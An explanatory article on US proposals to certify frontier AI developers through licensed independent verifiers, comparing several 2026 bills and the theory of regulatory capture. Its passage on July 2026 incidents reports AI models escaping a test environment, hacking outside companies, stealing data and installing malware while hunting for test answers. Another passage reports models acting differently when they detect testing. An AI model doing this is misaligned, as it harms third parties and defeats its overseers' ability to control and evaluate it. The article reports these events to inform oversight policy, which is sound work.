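# Mandatory federal certification of AI developers and the independence of third-party certifiers

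## What certification of an AI developer means and why it is proposed

Certification is a formal statement by an authorized outside body that a company or product meets a set standard. It has long been used for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed versions of it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several bills before the US Congress would require the largest of these companies to undergo outside assessment, in most versions by government-licensed private organizations. As of early December 2026, none has passed, and the United States has no federal law on the certification of AI developers.

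### Tests, audits, certificates and licences

In a test, someone runs a model on chosen tasks and records what it does. An audit is broader and may include many tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An audit may end in a long report without a verdict.

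A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria set in advance, so an independent evaluation has to come first. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, includes a definition of this kind. A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. If the law forbids the release of a model without a certificate, the certificate works as a licence, and NTIA accordingly treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. Governments can also license the certifiers, which determines who may issue certificates but not whether anyone needs one.

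A certificate is less reliable the more the certifier had to trust the developer's unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the assessor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the assessor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so a certificate issued in the next few years would still depend partly on claims the certifier could not verify.

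### An everyday case: electrical equipment at work

Electrical equipment in American workplaces is an example of how the roles work together. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to follow safety standards set by a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Those standards require most electric equipment to have approval from a private "nationally recognized testing laboratory".

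Standards organizations, not OSHA, write the technical requirements by consensus, as OSHA explains in *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010). The laboratory tests a sample or prototype against them. If the sample passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to check that the production run will match it, issues a certificate, and authorizes the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on each unit. Its inspectors return periodically. An employer breaks the rules by using unapproved equipment, or by modifying an approved product and continuing to use it without a new approval. OSHA recognizes each laboratory only for named test standards, requires it to be independent of makers and sellers, and re-evaluates it regularly.

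Under most of the AI bills, an office in the Commerce Department would play OSHA's role, and a private certifier, which the bills call an independent verification organization (IVO), would play the laboratory's. The analogy is weakest on standards. Electrical laboratories use settled consensus tests, but *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A certified motor also stays much as it left the factory, while AI systems keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions about them to become misleading within days or weeks.

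### Certifying a company or certifying a model

The electrical laboratory both tests a product and inspects a factory. AI certification proposals differ over which of these matters more. Certifying a model means vouching for its behaviour, for instance that it refuses to help build a weapon. Certifying a company means vouching for its processes, including whether it tests its models' behaviour before every release, who can overrule a bad result, and how well it guards its models against theft.

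Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would instead attach each finding to a defined service, version and use, not to a developer or brand as a whole. The same model may draft emails, which needs no outside check, and screen job applicants, which may well need one. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, would go further and certify real-world outcomes, because a test score describes a model only under controlled conditions.

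The best argument for the company-level view, at least for catastrophic risk, is probably in the same paper. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a certifier who has only test results may be certifying behaviour that the model shows only during tests. Training records, incident logs and interviews with staff are harder for a model to influence. But a company certificate cannot replace an examination of the model, because a developer with good procedures can still produce a dangerous system.

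### Why outsiders, and why by law

One reason for outside assessment is that readers cannot judge from published information alone whether a developer is careful. Many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues add that developers have a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also profits from releasing it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early.

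Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the problem as a "market for lemons", a term from the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who cannot tell a safe system from one that is merely well advertised discount all claims equally, so a firm that spends heavily on safety earns no premium for it. Voluntary disclosure does little to help, because a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors information to use against it, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids that risk.

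None of this by itself requires a statute. The argument for making audits mandatory is that they cost money. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear an expense their rivals avoid, and the public stays exposed to the weakest firms in the industry.

### From the licensing calls of 2023 to the bills of 2026

The national debate over certifying AI developers began with calls for licences. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged regulation at a Senate hearing, and Microsoft also called for regulation that month. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites both among the calls to license large language models. OpenAI also told NTIA that developers could need a licence to create the most capable models. Critics suspected self-interest. Engine, a group that answered NTIA's request for comments,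 warned of a "regulatory moat" that would protect established companies from startups.

In July 2023 Senator John Thune, a Republican, circulated a draft bill under which companies would test and certify their own systems, Axios (2023) reported. This was not certification in the strict sense, because no outside body would vouch for the companies or their systems. The strictest duties would apply to "critical high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice. The Commerce Department would plan how companies would show compliance with government standards, and could sue a company that did not correct a violation. Thune's office preferred self-certification to licensing because it expected fewer bottlenecks in Washington.

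Academics were also cautious. Guha and colleagues observed that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI, and that relying on private auditors meant trusting in their independence and accuracy, both "notoriously difficult" to secure. By January 2026 researchers had become more receptive to private auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose several dozen contributors included staff of assessment organizations, universities and policy institutes, proposed a profession of private auditors and a body to oversee it.

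State legislatures acted before Congress. Kalkar and colleagues list four state measures from 2026. A Virginia law in April provides for a study of IVOs, and a Connecticut pilot programme followed in May. An Illinois law in July requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A California framework in September lets the state designate IVOs but does not require developers to use one. In Congress, a discussion draft in June and the FRONTIER AI Act in July both proposed mandatory assessment by licensed IVOs.

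In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models, one public and one still in testing, had escaped an isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A contractor had given a test environment internet access by mistake. The models stole data in one of these break-ins and installed malicious software in another.

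Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, drew the same lesson as many in Washington: the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to report them, and no independent institution could have found them, confirmed them or forced their disclosure. Both support the FRONTIER Act, but their argument proves somewhat less than they want, because a duty to report incidents would meet part of the complaint without any certifier. The break-ins also did not give rise to the idea, since the June draft came first. They do support the company-level view of certification, because they happened inside the developers' own testing, which a certificate about a model's behaviour at release would not cover. Anthropic also found its cases by going back through records that an outsider could have read.

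Congress has not yet passed any of these proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills, including one with an outside-audit requirement, had cleared committee by mid-September but had not reached the House floor. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier-AI bills, one of them still a discussion draft. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but that deadline comes from an agreement with the companies, not a statute.

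### Capture

An outside assessor is of little use if it is captured. A regulator or certifier is captured when it serves the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his account, industries most want control over the entry of rivals, which they prefer to a cash subsidy because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s were looser where railroads made long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks. The "moat" objection to AI licensing, that it would protect established developers from new rivals,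 is the same argument.

Capture can affect the people who apply the law as well as the law itself, which was Stigler's concern. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes several ways this can happen. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for money. Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to court fee-paying banks with the promise of lax oversight, and it let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was. Officials may also go easy on firms that could later offer them better-paid jobs, or rely on a firm for information they cannot check. Or they may come to share a firm's outlook through long contact, without any bargain. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 works on this last form and consider it usually a greater threat than bribery in established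 democracies. AI seems prone to capture, since *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) links capture to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulators.

Suspecting capture is easy, however, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to how often scholars stop there. On their definition an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly directs that regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To show this, a critic must:

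- set out an account of the public interest that evidence could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Lenient decisions alone do not prove that an industry has captured its regulator. They may result from error, coincidence, or a policy that serves the public and also happens to suit the firms. This is an objection to Stigler, who inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. Evidence of some industry influence is therefore not a reason to abolish regulation.

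Their bar is very high. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes their own admission that probably no case clears it without controversy. Kwak meets the same difficulty with financial deregulation, which had respectable public-interest arguments at the time. Certificates should be easier to judge, because the public has a fairly definite interest in their being true, and a second assessor can repeat part of the work (a back-check) and count the false passes. Intent will usually stay hidden, but if false passes become more common when the assessed firm pays the certifier, and rarer when someone else does, that is good evidence that payment is influencing the results, whether or not anyone planned it.

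Any bill that relies on certification must specify what standard the certifier applies and how the certifier stays independent. Congress could set explicit rules in advance, such as a score limit on a named test, or it could require each developer to write down, follow and document its own safety process for an outsider to review. Some critics say explicit rules are easier for firms to game. The developer may also choose the certifier, pay it and control what it sees, and pessimists expect such certifiers to end up serving the firms they audit. Accounting, credit rating, pollution control, aviation and medical devices already depend on private certifiers, and experience in those fields can be used to test both claims.

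## The federal proposals: who is covered and what they must do

Much of the current debate in Congress starts from H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, whose name stands for "Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. They introduced the 74-page FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members of each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and other members have offered stricter ones. The July text is still worth reading closely because it lays out step by step how a private certifier would assess a developer.

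### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each sustain a quadrillion operations a second would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on a developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

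| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
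| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for ongoing assessment |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, described the approach as targeted at a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The thresholds do keep the number small, but they leave an odd gap because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier and would not have to publish a framework or undergo outside review.

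The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review them every two years, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms usually reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so the thresholds may need to be lowered, which only Congress could do. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would not add a parent company's revenue to that of a laboratory the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting error.

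Every frontier developer, whatever its size, has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The term covers loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output). The escape that OpenAI disclosed in July would probably qualify. It is less clear how the rule would apply to Anthropic's earlier break-ins, which nobody at the company noticed for months. The 72 hours start only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so they may never start for a company that does not look for incidents.

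### A yearly audit and an ongoing assessment

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Among other things, the framework has to explain:

- what thresholds the developer uses to identify a dangerous capability;
- how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- how it protects the weights from theft.

The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, and the developer would decide the rest.

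An outside auditor checks once a year whether the developer has done what it promised in its framework. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must be competent in the field but needs no government licence. The audit can show that a developer kept its promises without showing that it is safe, because a company that promises only the required minimum can comply easily.

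The IVO assessment, which applies only to very large developers, is meant to fill that gap. A licensed IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, both for released models and for those used only internally. The compliance auditor gives its report to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy and forwards it to the government within 30 days. The IVO must instead send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold or delay a bad result.

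A bad result would not by itself stop a release. Under the bill, a developer can be fined for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a filing, misleading the government or breaking its own framework. But the bill contains no express fine for inadequate safeguards or for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might require developers to act on a bad result. However, that phrase appears in the part of the bill on overseeing IVOs, so it could refer to them instead.

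The assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers then have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to retain a certifier, and the first report could take another six months. Even if the government licensed an IVO on the day the rules appeared, the first report might not arrive until two years after enactment. If no organization qualified for a licence, these developers would never have to retain a certifier.

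### When the bill counts a risk as acceptable

The IVO assesses a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards reach that level if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

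The bill does not give a formula for weighing benefits against risks. The most natural reading is a comparison of expected values. If benefit *i* has probability *pᵢ* and value *bᵢ*, and catastrophe *j* has probability *qⱼ* with the safeguards in place and cost *cⱼ*, then the safeguards are acceptable when

Σ *pᵢbᵢ* > Σ *qⱼcⱼ*.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $80 billion and the only catastrophe under consideration would cost $2 trillion. The model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4 percent. The definition sets no upper limit on risk, so if the expected benefits double, the permitted chance doubles to 8 percent.

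The definition also compares total benefits with total risks, whereas an economist would normally ask whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe from 3 percent to 1 percent, avoiding $40 billion in expected losses. Under the bill's definition, the developer would not have to adopt it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk at 3 percent.

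A fixed ceiling on risk would not be easy to apply either, since nobody can estimate these probabilities very precisely. But the bill's standard also requires an estimate of the benefits, which are uncertain too, and does not specify who makes that estimate or how to weigh deaths against revenue. The IVOs would decide much of what the standard means in practice. Each proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, so two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same safeguards.

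### One assessment cycle

Suppose an IVO finds on March 1 that a very large developer monitors its internal AI agents too loosely. If everyone used all the time allowed, the cycle would run as follows:

- **March 1:** The IVO sends its report, with recommended corrections, to the Under Secretary and the developer.
- **March 15:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. It has 14 days.
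- **March 22:** The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. It has seven days from the developer's reply.
- **March 31:** The developer files its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary. It has 30 days from the original report, and by the same date must publish a summary and a redacted copy.
- **September 1:** The next report is due, because the IVO must submit one at least every six months.

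The IVO's opinion in March may rest on promises, because the developer can list actions it only "intends" to take. Whether the developer kept those promises might not be known until September. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check that the developer has made the corrections.

A faster track applies if a new capability or new information means that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer and the IVO then have seven days each to respond, and the developer must file with the government by day 21.

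If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes that determination, so an IVO that spent three weeks deciding whether a risk was imminent could still meet the deadline.

### Fines and emergency orders

A very large developer that breaches its assessment duties faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If it shut its IVO out of its records for 60 days, the maximum fine would be $60 million. That is 1.2 percent of the $5 billion in revenue that helps put a company in the top tier.

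The comparison understates the fine for a company near the threshold, because the $5 billion covers three years. Such a company takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would cost it more than a fifth of its revenue while the breach lasted. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and would lose less than 1 percent, so the fine deters the biggest developers least. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could also ask a court to order compliance, and the court order is probably the greater threat to a company of that size.

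The bill's real power to stop a model lies in its emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with or without a referral from an IVO. The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. It then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
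2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

The two orders together could halt a model for up to 135 days without a renewal. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

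The same section would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could not use informal pressure or another statute to stop a release on that ground.

### State law and Trahan's revision

The most heated argument over the bill's early versions was about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so many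 state laws.

The July bill preempts less state law, but its preemption has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for minors. The sponsors evidently meant the clause to cover laws already in force, although the word "new" could be read as sparing them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

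The narrower clause won the bill some support. Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill unusually promising and noted that states would generally keep their authority over how AI is deployed and used. Capitol Releases, which collects statements from congressional offices, carried praise from an advocacy group, the Alliance for a Better Future, and from Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom. Freedman argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, so government should rely on competing private verifiers and hold them accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom has long promoted that model, so his support was to be expected.

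Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues, who consider that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking. It is unclear whether she lost his support because of the change on state law.

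### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service reported. It would require a licence for each advanced model before release, and IVOs would carry out the assessments. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. In September, Schiff had named "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies as one of the most promising ideas in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He argued that only legislation could make every company accept them, and noted that the largest AI companies were asking for regulation.

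The SAFE AI Act relies less on private certifiers. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT), released an outline on November 19 and, as Targeted News Service reported, a discussion draft on December 2.

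SAFE is also the only one of the three to address the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

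In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy stresses clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, and Beyer says the sponsors are still taking advice on the text. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three bills and note that it is the only one with a Republican backer. Their main complaint is that the emergency powers would take effect almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months. The same complaint applies to the July version of FRONTIER, since its first IVO report could take even longer.

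Both MONITOR and SAFE were only days old in early December, and outside groups had had little time to take positions on them.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would leave out private certifiers and give the job to a different department, the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in 2025. The department's evaluation programme would include standardized and sometimes classified tests, and teams would attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity, developers could not deploy a covered system unless they met the programme's obligations, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. That figure is a minimum, whereas FRONTIER's $1 million is a maximum. At the minimum rate, a 60-day violation would cost $60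 million, which is FRONTIER's limit for a single breach.

Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the programme is partly meant to inform later legislation by giving Congress the test data it needs to base regulation on evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization" (U.S. Senate text). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation of theirs.

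### The draft Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. They would have to report any imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

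Anthropic's spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Safety advocates were unimpressed. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suspected that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He added that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

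Some of that criticism also applies to the July version of FRONTIER, which uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and also lets the government act only when the risk is imminent. But FRONTIER covers more kinds of harm, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and lets the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order afterwards. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove the imminent risk to a court. This difference is considerable when the government has only hours to act. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

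### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who assesses | Approval needed before release? | Who sets the standard | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed IVOs for very large developers; other outside auditors check compliance | No | Congress sets a benefit-risk test; Commerce sets minimum framework rules; IVOs propose methods | Overrides state rules for developers on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | Introduced July 23 |
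| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | IVOs | No | No binding federal safety standard | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Summary released November 19; no Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Yes | New Commerce Department regulator | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards; Commerce can block release | Federal government | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft released December 2 |
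| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy programme | Developer must first meet the programme's obligations | Department of Energy | None stated | Introduced 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | No | Draft lists the imminent risks that evaluators must report | Overrides some state laws; wording under revision | Not introduced |

Any of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which may help the bills that do not override state law.

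### The White House accord

While Congress debates, the White House has obtained promises from the companies. On September 29, 2026, AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In early December the White House task force on AI set December 31 as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the deadline. They also agreed to form internal safety teams by then. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

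The accord will put auditors in place sooner than any of the bills could, but certification also requires a set standard. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are finished, so an auditor who starts in December will at first have no common standard for judging those controls. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that signed can leave, and a developer that never signed has no obligations under it. But under FRONTIER, a very large developer that operated without an IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day and ordered by a court to hire one.

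## Private certifiers or government evaluators

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have licensed private organizations assess frontier developers, while the SAFE AI Act would have government employees do it. Both sides mostly accept that government should decide what level of safety is sufficient, but they disagree about who is better placed to check for it and which evaluators companies would find easier to influence.

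### Regulatory markets

The theory behind the IVO, which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call a regulatory market, comes from their work. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most knowledge about frontier models sits inside a few private companies. Governments therefore cannot write detailed technical requirements, and they leave the job to the companies and to industry-led standards bodies. As a result, private firms decide how much risk the public must accept.

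A regulatory market would split the work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and devise their own tests and requirements for achieving that outcome.
3. Each developer must sign up with a licensed regulator and meet its requirements. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government.
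4. The government checks whether each regulator is achieving the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

Hadfield compares this to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the rules. FINRA has no competitor, but Hadfield wants several regulators in each field. She expects competition to draw investment into better ways of testing AI. The government can also credibly threaten to close one regulator only if others can take over its clients.

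She accepts that developers might capture a private regulator, since a regulator that pleases them wins more business. But the regulator would lose all its business if the government found that it had failed. It could also pay for more expertise than an agency whose budget depends on politics, which would make it harder to mislead. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, and may be less likely.

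The argument depends on the government being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by counting accidents, but catastrophes are too rare for that method to work. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2 percent chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.995⁵, or about 98 percent, under the strict regulator and 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, under the lax one. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which regulator was strict. To find out, the government would have to test models itself or repeat some of the regulators' work, which requires the expertise that the argument assumes it lacks.

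Hadfield replies that overseeing regulators takes different, or perhaps less, technical capacity. There should be fewer regulators than developers, the government can demand the regulators' data as a condition of their licences, and each regulator has a reason to expose its rivals' failures. But the small number of leading frontier AI developers, about five, is a problem. If three regulators shared five clients, at least one would have no more than one client and could not afford to lose it.

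### Private governance and the IVO

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed voluntary certification. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit participating developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from certain lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, but would lose that protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly.

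Ball anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient certifier. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, even one that had never caused it trouble. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use, since the commission would have to penalize several developers for one certifier's failure.

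Ball's case against a central government regulator goes beyond capture by AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose from AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI's work. Companies might also refuse to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. Congress may also not fund the agency. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have support from both parties, yet the bureau lacks money and relies on outdated computer systems.

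Underfunding is probably his best argument, but it also counts against his own plan, which needs a government commission capable of auditing the auditors.

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned the idea into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. SB 813, a California bill based on that model, failed this session. Connecticut's pilot allows the state to approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

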